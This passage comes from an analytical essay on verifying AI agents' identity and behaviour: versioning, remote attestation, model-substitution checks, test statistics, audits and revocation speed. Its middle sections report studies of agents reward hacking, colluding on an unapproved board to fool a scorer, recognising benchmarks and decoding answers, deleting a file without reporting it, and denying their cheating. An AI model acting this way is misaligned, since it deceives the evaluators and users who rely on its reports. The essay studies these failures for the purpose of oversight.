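Versioning also has practical limits. The April draft sets a threshold of 1,000 registrations an hour for a Registration Authority, or 24,000 a day. If a million agents each changed once a day, registering the new versions would take more than forty authorities of that capacity.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate version of the same problem, in which a dishonest operator builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. It proposes tying an agent's identity to a hash of its model and to a "behavioural fingerprint", a record of how the agent performs over time. If the agent's live performance no longer matches the record, a checker can flag it without relying on the organisation that certified the model.

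Their two measures work much better together than separately. The operator of support.example.com rents its model through an online service and may have no access to the weights, in which case it can't hash them. Even if the supplier published a hash, customers couldn't tell whether the hashed model was the one answering them. Secure hardware could help to prove this, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so that their design can work on ordinary machines. Detecting a change therefore depends mainly on the behavioural check, which can detect only changes that affect whatever it measures. An agent could keep its speed and its success rate on routine tasks while granting refunds much more readily.

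Later ANS documents may narrow the gap. Courtney and colleagues list proof of the running software, including attestation by secure hardware, as future work. Their April draft was set to expire on 15 October 2026, and some details are unsettled. GoDaddy describes a grace period of 24 to 72 hours before the system automatically revokes an old version, but the April draft sets no deadline for retiring one. Under the draft, search services drop an agent after a confirmed mismatch, while the design document keeps the agent active, adds a warning to the log and leaves scoring services to lower its rating.

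### Websites change too

A bank can change its website several times a day under one domain name and one certificate, and nobody expects it to register each change. The web has worked well enough this way, so someone who runs a website might wonder why changes to an agent need to be registered.

The usual reply is that people delegate less to a website than to an agent. A customer who pays a bill online sees the amount and the payee before paying. Even if the bank has redesigned the page, the customer can still stop if the amount looks wrong. A payment agent that deals with an invoicing agent may complete the transaction before anyone looks at it.

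That reply is right about people browsing but too simple for the web as a whole. Companies already use online services for payroll and card payments without anyone checking each transaction as it happens. They rely on contracts, advance notice of changes, numbered API versions and their own tests. Operators of agents could use the same methods without putting a version in the agent's name.

How much a change matters depends mostly on whether someone checks the agent's output before it takes effect. A support agent that drafts replies for an employee to approve can change without notice, much as a website does, and the employee will catch many of the errors. If the agent issues refunds itself, customers and the operator have more reason to want notice of a change.

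It is also harder to give useful notice of a model update. When a bank alters its payment form, its developers can say which page they changed and test that page. A model update can affect any task the agent performs, including tasks the supplier never tested. Even if OpenAI had announced the GPT-4o update in advance, it couldn't have warned anyone about the flattery, because it hadn't recognised the problem. But operators would still have known when to run their own tests.

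### Package registries and extension stores

Software package registries are in some ways a closer precedent than domain names, because they were built to track changes under a fixed name. On npm, which carried postmark-mcp, a developer who has published version 1.0.15 of a package can't later publish different code under that number. A user can also keep a lock file, which records the exact version of each package and a hash of its contents. The installer then rejects any package whose contents don't match the hash.

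A company that had locked postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code until it chose to update. Users couldn't tell from the version number that 1.0.16 was malicious, and anyone who updated automatically received it. But after Koi's discovery, companies could check whether they had installed that version and so had been exposed.

A package's version number is dependable because the user receives a copy of the software and can check its hash. A company that downloads a package can also inspect it and keep running the same copy for years. When an agent runs on its operator's machines, the customer receives only answers, and the agent's version number comes with no hash to check. The package precedent therefore applies well to the parts an operator installs, such as tools and openly available models, but poorly to an agent that a customer reaches over a network.

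Browser extensions are more like agents in how people use them. An extension can read pages and act inside the user's accounts, and it normally updates without the user's approval. A change of owner can matter as much as a change of code. In 2020, the developer of The Great Suspender, a popular Chrome extension that saved memory by pausing unused tabs, sold it to a buyer whose identity was unclear. The extension stayed in users' browsers under the same name until Google removed it in February 2021 because it contained malware.

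Google at least had the extension's code, because developers must upload each new version to its store. An agent index usually receives a card and some addresses. To review updates as a store does, it would need access to the operator's code, prompts and model, and many operators would refuse. Even with that access, it couldn't review what the agent later reads or saves to memory.

One rule from the extension stores might transfer more easily. If an update to a Chrome extension requires significant new permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. A company can apply a similar rule to an agent that works inside its systems, for example by letting the agent read invoices but requiring fresh approval before it can pay them. The company controls those permissions itself, so the rule works even if the operator never reports a change. The rule wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp,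 because it already had permission to send email, which was all it needed to send copies.

### What counts as one agent

All of this assumes that there is one agent behind the name. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a fictional example to show how uncertain that can be. A user lets a Claude agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself, which work with a GPT-based service, a group of small Qwen agents and the user's Alexa. Months later, the FBI arrives because something in the group had connected the house to a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the particular Claude that approved the connection.

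Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original Claude and its copies are one agent or eighteen. They began as identical software, but each then had its own task and memory. The GPT service comes from another company, yet it may have worked so closely with the Claudes that the whole group acted as one agent.

Under ANS, whether copies of an agent appear as one agent or several depends on how the operator sets up its domain names. Eighteen copies behind support.example.com would appear as one agent, or as eighteen if the operator gave each copy a subdomain and registered it. The design document requires an agent to sign a transaction with the key for its identity certificate, which ties the transaction to a declared version. If all the copies share that key, the signature can't show which of them acted.

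For many purposes this is harmless. A customer with a wrong invoice needs to reach the company that sent it, and may not care which copy of the agent made the error. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an AI's action to a responsible human "thin" identity. They think the law will also need "thick" identity, which picks out lasting AI agents with stable, coherent goals. In their view, AIs will increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, so penalties will sometimes have to affect the AI's own ability to pursue its goals. A penalty that falls on the wrong AI wouldn't deter the one that caused the harm.

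Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. A digital certificate would mark each of its official acts, and the AI in charge could give subordinate AIs limited permission to use it. Since a subordinate with different goals might waste or steal the A-corp's resources, the AI in charge would have a strong reason to choose and supervise its subordinates carefully. A-corps that did this badly would tend to run out of money. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, however many models and copies they contain.

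This is a clever way to avoid deciding whether two copies are "really" the same. The law would count the entities that hold assets, much as it counts companies regardless of how many employees took part in a decision. But the approach depends on large assumptions. Competition might take years to remove badly run A-corps, and one could do serious harm before it ran out of money. Losing its assets might not deter an AI willing to risk everything for a single goal.

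An A-corp could also replace its model and remain the same legal entity. A customer could still sue it, but the auditor of support.example.com would need to know which model was answering customers. An index could store separate identifiers for the entity that owns the agent and the configuration that the auditor examined. An operator that runs many copies could give each its own key and keep a private record of what each one did. The public index would then need only one entry for the group, and an investigator could ask the operator which copy had signed a disputed transaction.

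## What evidence about behaviour can show

Domain control validation gives a yes-or-no answer, and any certificate authority can repeat the check in seconds with a fresh token, without relying on the previous checker's judgement.

A company that wants to rely on support.example.com needs to know how the agent will act in cases that haven't come up yet. The agent's operator can offer several kinds of evidence, none of which is as easy to recheck:

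| Evidence | What someone signs | How a stranger could recheck it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain control validation | The applicant controlled this name at this time | Repeat the check with a new token |
| Remote attestation | This machine loaded software with this hash | Verify the signature and compare the hash with that of published code |
| Test results | This version got this score on these tasks | Run the tests again, given access to the agent and the tasks |
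| Outside audit | This auditor examined the agent against this standard on this date | Hire another auditor |
| Transaction records | These customers completed or disputed these transactions | Ask the customers |

### Which software a machine has loaded

Remote attestation is hardware-signed proof of which software is loaded on a distant machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that shields its contents from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs a report that contains the measurement. The signing key never leaves the hardware, and the chip's manufacturer or the cloud provider vouches for the key. A customer verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects, which won't match if someone has changed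 even one line of code.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a promise many operators make, that a guardrail (a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs) protects their users. Users can't see whether the guardrail is running. The operator therefore loads an open-source guardrail into the trusted environment first and its private agent second, so that every message passes through the guardrail. With each reply, the hardware signs the guardrail's measurement and a hash of the request and the reply. The user can then confirm that this guardrail handled this reply, while the operator keeps its prompts secret.

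Jin and colleagues built the system on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They then attacked it by editing the guardrail's code, corrupting the signed report and altering the reply. The verification step caught all 210 attempts. The trusted environment made the agent and its guardrail 25% to 38% slower. Each report took about a tenth of a second to produce and five milliseconds to verify. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical ordinary machine that could run the agent for one cent an hour.

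The proof is therefore hard to forge and easy to check, but it supports only a weak conclusion about behaviour. In the same experiments, one of the guardrails caught 54% of unsafe content, and the unsafe content it missed would also have come with a valid proof. An operator can also study the open-source guardrail and write replies that get past it. Jin and colleagues warn operators not to advertise the proof as proof of safety.

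The measurement also leaves out the agent itself, which the operator loads later. In these experiments, GPT-5.1 ran on outside servers. The hardware could help show which service the program had contacted, but not what that service was running. The operator of support.example.com rents its model, so it would face the same limit.

An operator that runs an open model entirely inside the trusted environment can prove more. But according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), such evidence shows that a system "was launched with the approved software state". The evidence also depends on a current list of approved hashes and on trust in the hardware's maker. The measurement doesn't cover anything the agent reads or remembers after launch. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave.

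Some designs cover more of the agent. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a monitor compares the agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if any differs. So far this is a simulation without hardware signatures. The monitor identifies each tool by its module and function name, so it might miss a malicious update that kept both names, as the one to postmark-mcp could have. It also checks only when a request first arrives. If the agent passes the work to an agent at another company, nobody checks the second agent.

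### Checking a model from the outside

Customers without hardware proof can still test whether a service runs the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can advertise a large model but serve a smaller one, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and money.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared the answers from 24 unofficial model services with those of the official models. Eleven failed the check, and another three deviated substantially. Two that claimed to offer GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. Official suppliers may well be far more reliable than these resellers, but an agent operator that buys cheap access from a reseller could declare the wrong model in an index in good faith.

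A dishonest provider can try to defeat such checks by recognising unusual test questions and sending them to the real model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. A tester therefore needs questions that look like ordinary traffic.

Better checks need some cooperation from the provider. A model normally chooses each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the checker use the same random seed. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model and compares its predictions with the provider's tokens. If the provider is honest, nearly all of them should match. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a heavily quantized copy from the genuine model almost perfectly.

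*EigenAI* (2026) aims for an exact match. Its developers repeatedly ran 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with the same type of graphics processor, and the hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. A different type of processor gave tiny rounding differences, so a checker needs matching hardware as well as the model.

With these methods, identifying a model is fairly close to domain control validation, because a second checker can repeat the work and get the same answer. But they suit open models best, since a checker needs its own copy of the weights. A customer who has confirmed the model still doesn't know whether it will follow the refund policy.

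### What a clean test result supports

An operator can test an agent's behaviour before deployment. The operator or an outside tester then signs a statement giving the version tested, the tasks, the score and the date.

Suppose an agent completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

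(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, and a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. A single failure in those 30,000 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The tester would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000 again.

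Even that rate may not be good enough. An agent that takes a million actions a day and fails once in every 10,000 will fail 100 times a day. To show that it fails less than once a day on average, a tester would need three million clean trials. The agent may be much safer than the bound, but the tester can't know that from the trials alone.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the agent's future work. Running one refund request 30,000 times shows very little about how the agent handles other requests. If the supplier updates the model, the trials describe a system that customers no longer use. The tester can argue that the new model is similar, but the formula doesn't support that argument, and strictly the count restarts from zero.

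A change of situation can affect an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

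A tester who had examined these agents only on their own could have honestly reported a low failure rate, but the report would have stopped being a useful guide once an operator put the agents in a team. The effect also lasted when Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

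The trials may not be independent either. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the scorer. Results from 1,200 agents that share tricks are much less informative than results from 1,200 separate trials.

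A model may also recognise a test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects examples. In one, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also behave better during tests than at work. Its clean trials would then bound its failure rate only for situations in which it thinks it is being tested.

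### How far measured cheating depends on the scenarios

Agents do differ a great deal in how often they cheat. The security firm Gray Swan publishes its own safety tests of AI models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026. For its reward-hacking score, the firm gives each of 20 models 25 scenarios, measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, and averages across the scenarios. These are some of the results that Gray Swan and Faisal report:

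| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios include everyday work. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

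The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, and a company choosing a model should probably pay attention to it. Smaller gaps are less informative. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain.

An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, but a customer whose work resembled that scenario should expect a rate much closer to 100%. The ranking also changes with the type of failure. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

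Other testers have measured cheating in other ways, with very different results. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* by the Chinese journalist 茄子 (2026). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. MIRI reports that the evaluator METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another set of tasks.

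The wording of the instructions matters too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so they passed about 15% by cheating. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. It cautioned that such figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

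Kouremetis then added a strict warning against cheating, and the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when warned. Operators write their own instructions, so an agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra could easily cheat more or less often than Gray Swan's figure of 0.8%. An index that displays such a score should also give the test, the date and the instructions, and show whether the tester examined the operator's agent or only its underlying model.

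### Outside audits

An auditor can examine things that a test of the agent's answers would miss, such as who can edit the prompt, whether anything outside the model limits the size of a refund, and whether the company backs up its data. Company procedures often change more slowly than models do, so an audit of them may stay useful for longer than test scores.

The auditor signs a report that it examined a particular system against a particular standard on a particular date. The report becomes less reliable as the system changes, and the auditor may have to trust the operator to show it the system that customers use. The operator often pays for the audit. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also buy private evaluations from it, according to Faisal.

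Remote attestation can deal with part of this problem by tying an audit to the model that customers actually reach. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a method with these steps:

1. The auditor loads its test code and questions into a trusted execution environment, and the model's provider loads the model. Neither can see the other's material.
2. The environment runs the tests. The hardware signs a record that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result, and a public transparency log stores the record.
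3. When a customer later uses the model in another such environment, the environment checks the model's hash against the log and refuses to run a different one. Each reply comes with a signed link to the audit result.

If the provider swapped the model the day after the audit, as in the support.example.com case, step 3 would detect the swap. But the provider has to take part, because an operator that only rents the model can't load the weights itself.

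The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small version of Llama 3.1 in the trusted environment at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. They expect graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the cost from about 48 times that of an unprotected graphics processor to about five times.

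More money would not remove every limitation. Researchers have found several ways to attack trusted hardware, and a customer still has to trust its maker. The proof also covers only the tests that the auditor chose. For example, the prototype model produced toxic replies in 2.4% of cases on one benchmark. A customer could be confident that this score was genuine, but it would not show how the model handles refunds.

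### Records of past transactions

Real work provides many more cases than any test, and they are the kind customers actually bring. An agent that takes a million actions a day completes 30,000 in about 43 minutes. If an established agent's records are honest, they are probably the best evidence of how it behaves. A scoring service could sign a statement that the agent completed 40,000 transactions over 90 days and that customers disputed 12 of them.

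Customers dispute only the errors they notice. If they spot one overcharge in ten, 12 disputes mean about 120 overcharges. The agent's own reports won't reliably reveal the rest. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Records from the other party or the payment company are much better evidence.

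A fraudster can also manufacture a good record. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register identities and copy models at almost no cost, and can therefore run many agents that appear to be separate customers. Suppose 1,000 such agents each buy a $10 item from the fraudster's own shop. The fraudster keeps the $10,000 and pays only the fees for a record of 1,000 satisfied customers. One stolen payment of $50,000 would make the effort worthwhile.

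Scoring services can reduce the distortion fake customers cause by counting only customers whose identity someone has checked. Proof of identity therefore helps in judging behaviour, because it makes a crowd of fake customers more expensive to create.

Checking customers doesn't help if the agent changes owners. Someone can buy the company behind a well-rated agent, as in Sine's example of the procurement agent, and inherit its score. A good record on small transactions may also be weak evidence about large ones. An operator that has honestly fulfilled $20 orders for a year has had little to gain from cheating, but it could gain much more by cheating on its first $50,000 order.

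### What the signature on a claim establishes

NANDA's AgentFacts can carry most of this evidence. Each claim is a Verifiable Credential, a standard format for statements signed by an issuer. The fields include what the agent can do, how well it does it, any security audits and a hash of its list of software components. Each claim points to a list where the issuer can mark it as revoked.

Raskar and colleagues expect different issuers to serve different "trust zones", such as an industry or a region. Authorities in one zone can sign for those in another, so a client that trusts a hospital certifier might also accept another certifier that the hospital certifier has approved. They write that an authorised issuer must sign all AgentFacts, but their minimal schema also allows an agent to certify itself with its own key. A client that doesn't distinguish between the two could mistake an operator's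 claims about its own agent for an outside audit.

Suppose the AgentFacts for support.example.com include the claim "99.9% of refunds handled correctly", signed by an auditor and valid for a year. The signature shows that the holder of the auditor's key made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. The client can also check that the claim hasn't expired and that the auditor hasn't revoked it.

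The signature doesn't prove that the claim is true. The auditor might have run 3,000 clean trials, which would support the figure, or only 30, which would support about 90%. It might have tested an earlier model or copied the figure from the operator's brochure. Asking for two independent audits helps protect a client against a careless or dishonest auditor, but it helps less if both audits used the same public benchmark, because an agent that recognised the benchmark could pass both.

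NANDA also allows credentials that last less than five minutes, so that an issuer can withdraw a claim quickly. But signing an old test result again doesn't make the result more recent. The useful parts of such a claim are the version tested, the tasks, the number of trials and the number of failures, because they let a client judge it.

Hardware attestation reports could be sent the same way. The Internet Engineering Task Force published an architecture for remote attestation in 2023 and a standard token for attestation claims in 2025. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites both. Formats for the verifier's verdict were still drafts in May 2026.

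### The case for narrow claims

The claim that an agent behaves well is difficult to prove, partly because it covers so much. An operator could instead claim that the agent runs a particular model, can use three specific tools, and can refund at most $200 per order and $2,000 per day. Each part of this narrower claim has a yes-or-no answer. Hashes can identify the model and tools, at least where the operator controls the software, and the payment company can confirm the refund limits.

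The limits are especially valuable because they don't depend on how the model behaves. If a payment company declines every refund above $200 and the agent can't change that limit, a $50,000 refund can't go through, which even 30,000 trials without an error couldn't guarantee.

Listing an agent's limits in an index helps customers as well as the operator. If the index shows that support.example.com can refund up to $200, a customer who is offered $5,000 knows to confirm it with a person.

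Ramil and colleagues' design ties an agent's authority to a responsible person, with a budget and an end date. Otsuka and colleagues add that when one agent delegates work to another, the permissions should narrow at each step. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for computing clusters that derives limits from the job someone authorised and attests whether the agent's observed actions stayed within them. The attestation covers some of the agent's conduct as well as the loaded code.

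One objection is that individually authorised steps can together produce a result that nobody approved, as Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?*. For example, ten agents with a daily limit of $2,000 each can spend $20,000 a day between them. An operator can set a shared limit for the group, and AEGIS looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster for a similar reason.

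Limits are also hard to write for some kinds of harm. A rule can stop an agent from opening a patient's file, but it can't ensure that the agent summarises the file correctly. For work that depends on judgement, customers will still need tests and records of past behaviour, even though both have faults.

A limit can still work where the other evidence fails, though, if someone can write it. A valid domain name, an honest audit and a year of satisfied customers would not have stopped postmark-mcp from copying emails to its author. A mail service that delivered the agent's messages only to addresses on the company's customer list would have blocked the copies from the first day, even if nobody had noticed that the package had changed.

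## How fast records and revocations need to move

A mail service that restricts an agent's recipients can enforce the rule on every outgoing message. An index has no such control over the agent. If someone discovers that support.example.com is leaking customers' data, a warning in the index helps only once it reaches the people and agents that rely on the name. NANDA and the supporters of the DNS disagree about how quickly such warnings have to reach them.

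The argument treats three kinds of speed as one: how quickly a client can look up a record to find an agent, how quickly an operator can change that record when the agent moves or gains a new ability, and how quickly an issuer can withdraw trust from a key or an agent that is no longer safe to rely on. A system can be fast at one and slow at another. For example, a resolver can return a stored address in a millisecond even if the address has been wrong for an hour.

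*Upgrade or Switch*, by Raskar and colleagues, says that agents need all three within milliseconds, and that a DNS change can take 24 to 48 hours to reach everyone in the worst case. *Beyond DNS*, also by Raskar and colleagues, promises that changes to their own system will spread worldwide in under a second, and that credentials lasting less than five minutes "allow sub-second revocation".

### Looking up a record

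DNS lookups already take milliseconds. *Cache Me If You Can* (Moura, Heidemann and colleagues, 2019) describes 15 milliseconds as fast for a new query and 1 millisecond as typical when the resolver has a stored answer. The median for Uruguay's .uy was much slower, at 183 milliseconds, until its operators lengthened their TTLs, which let resolvers reuse more answers and cut the median to 28.7 milliseconds. ICANN's contractual standard, *Specification 10*, only requires a registry to answer 95% of ordinary queries within 500 milliseconds.

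Most other things an agent does take longer than that. *Upgrade or Switch* estimates that an agent needs 0.25 to 3 seconds to achieve an external goal, because its model has to generate text and other services have to reply. A 15-millisecond lookup adds 0.5% to 6% to that time. The delay would matter more to an agent that had to find a dozen unfamiliar agents one after another. At 183 milliseconds each, those lookups would take more than two seconds.

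Lookup speed is a weak reason to replace the DNS. Raskar and colleagues concede that nobody has measured whether agents need to find and authenticate each other in 5, 50 or 500 milliseconds. NANDA's own privacy option, which hides a client's interest in an agent from that agent's operator, adds 30 to 60 milliseconds, more than a fast new DNS query takes.

### Changing a record

Suppose support.example.com moves to a new server at noon, and its address record has a TTL of one hour. A resolver that fetched the record at 11:59 can keep sending customers to the old server until 12:59. If the operator plans the move, it can lower the TTL to one minute by 11:00. Every resolver that obeys TTLs will then have the new address by 12:01.

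Popular sites already use short TTLs. Engelbart, Kosek and colleagues (2025), in *From req/res to pub/sub*, looked up the 10,000 most popular domains in June 2025 and found that the TTLs of their address records clustered at values from 20 seconds to one hour. They then checked each record 300 times, once per TTL. Among records with TTLs of five minutes or less, at least one in ten changed 71 times or more. Among those with TTLs of ten minutes or more, at least nine in ten didn't change.

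Many DNS records are slow to change because most domains have little need for fast changes. In *Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values*, Afek and Litmanovich (2024) examined 200 domains and found that 83% changed their address less than once a month on average. The sample is small, and agents may move much more often than websites.

The 24-to-48-hour figure comes from a help page by DNS Made Easy, a company that sells DNS services. Raskar and colleagues attribute the delay to internet providers that ignore short TTLs. Some providers do ignore them. In *TTL Violation of DNS Resolvers in the Wild*, Bhowmick, Ashiq and colleagues (2023) changed a test record just after its TTL ran out and looked for resolvers that still gave the old address. They found that 8.74% of resolvers did so with a one-minute TTL, but only 0.31% with a 60-minute TTL, probably because some resolvers have a minimum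 storage time, which for most of them is less than an hour. The problem is also uneven. In China, 62% of the machines tested used a resolver that kept records too long. An operator with customers there can't count on a one-minute TTL, but these results give little support for a delay of one or two days.

A two-day delay is more plausible when someone changes the name servers for a whole zone. In 2019, Moura and colleagues found TTLs of 48 hours on the root zone's records for the name servers of .uy and Chile's .cl. But about 90% of resolvers in the .uy test used the much shorter TTL that Uruguay's own servers set. In a different measurement, for the Dutch .nl, the share was 52%. An agent that moves to a new machine doesn't need to change these records.

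Registries can also delay a change before any TTL begins. *Specification 10* gives a registry 60 minutes to update its name servers, as measured by 95% of test probes. Law Insider, a site that collects contract clauses, quotes a Verisign registry agreement with a limit of three minutes.

The DNS can be slow to correct an operator's mistake. If an administrator publishes a wrong address with a 12-hour TTL and corrects it a minute later, some resolvers will still give out the wrong one for almost 12 hours. Google and Cloudflare let anyone clear a name from their resolvers through a web page, but the administrator would have to repeat this for every resolver that offers the option, and many resolvers don't. A very short TTL limits the damage from a mistake but leaves a site more exposed to an outage at its DNS provider. When an attack disabled the DNS provider Dyn in 2016, sites with short TTLs,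 including Twitter and Netflix, became unreachable almost at once, because resolvers had discarded the old addresses and couldn't fetch new ones.

Researchers have proposed ways to correct records quickly without short TTLs. Afek and Litmanovich would have resolvers fetch a worldwide list of recently changed domains every minute and delete their stored copies of those domains' records. Engelbart and colleagues built a prototype in which a resolver subscribes to a record and the site's name server sends it each change immediately. The subscriptions need more memory and make the first lookup slower. *Upgrade or Switch* also lists a similar extension, DNS Push, as a way to update records globally in under one second.

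NANDA also relies on TTLs. The sample index record in *Beyond DNS* has a TTL of one hour, so a client could use an outdated copy for that long. The AgentFacts can set a TTL of one to six hours for stable endpoints, 5 to 15 minutes for rotating ones, and 30 to 60 seconds for those assigned by a routing service. According to Bhowmick and colleagues, the content network Akamai uses a TTL of 20 seconds for nearly all the domains it serves through ordinary DNS. NANDA's routing service can send each new request to a different machine, which is faster than waiting for any TTL to expire, but a load balancer behind a DNS name does the same. Raskar and colleagues mark sub-second reachability as only partly specified.

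### A credential that lasts five minutes

Withdrawing trust in an agent is harder than changing its address, because someone may be trying to prevent it. An operator that moves its agent wants every client to have the new address, but if someone has stolen the agent's key, the thief wants clients to keep accepting the old credential.

Suppose an issuer signs a credential for support.example.com at 12:00 that expires at 12:05. At 12:01 the issuer learns that the credential has been stolen and refuses to sign another. A client that checks only the signature and the expiry time will trust the thief for four more minutes. A five-minute lifetime therefore doesn't give sub-second revocation, since the exposure can last up to five minutes and averages two and a half if the issuer learns of thefts at random moments.

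For faster revocation, the client has to check the credential's status live. NANDA's issuers publish revocation lists, and *Beyond DNS* gives a revocation time of under one second. That may be achievable, but the speed would come entirely from the live check, so an issuer could revoke a one-year credential just as fast. The client would also have to fetch a fresh copy of the list each time and refuse to continue if the issuer's server didn't answer. *Beyond DNS* leaves the detailed revocation protocols to future work.

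Short-lived credentials also create work for the issuer. To renew one credential every five minutes for each agent, it has to produce about 3,300 signatures a second for a million agents, or 3.3 million a second for a billion. If the issuer's systems fail for longer than five minutes, all agents lose their credentials, whether they are honest or not.

### How revocation failed on the web

Certificate authorities (CAs) first published certificate revocation lists (CRLs), files browsers could download to see which certificates to reject. The lists became unwieldy as the web grew. CAs then introduced the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which let a browser check a single certificate with the CA during a visit.

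This made every visit depend on the CA's server as well as the website's, and heise online's *Schedule published* describes the CAs' servers as notoriously overloaded and unstable. If browsers refused to open a page without an answer, one CA's breakdown could make thousands of working websites unreachable. Browsers that used OCSP therefore generally opened the page anyway, which is called soft-fail. But an attacker who can intercept a connection, and so use a stolen certificate, can usually block the OCSP query too, so the check gave little protection against the attack it was meant to stop.

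OCSP was also bad for privacy, since each query revealed to the CA which site someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Stapling, added later, fixed this by having the website fetch the CA's signed answer and send it with the certificate. But an attacker with a stolen certificate could leave the answer out. Another addition, Must-Staple, marked a certificate so that browsers would reject it if the answer was missing. Few site owners wanted it because, as security researcher Scott Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, it made a site's availability depend on a server that its owner didn't control.

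Let's Encrypt stopped accepting any requests for Must-Staple certificates on 7 May 2025 and turned off its OCSP service on 6 August, under the timetable in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024). At its busiest that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025). Aas gives privacy as the main reason for ending the service and the cost of running it as another.

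Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as certificate revocation lists (CRLs), but browsers no longer have to download each certificate authority's (CA's) list during a visit. Browser makers collect the lists and send the processed results to their users' browsers in advance. Chrome receives a selection of important revocations, while Firefox receives a compressed set that covers nearly all of them. The browser can then check a certificate without contacting anyone, so the check reveals nothing to the CA, and an attacker can't defeat it by blocking a query. However, the browser's copy can still be hours old, and the arrangement needs a company that updates a large share of all clients. No company does that for agents.

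### Why expiry proved more dependable

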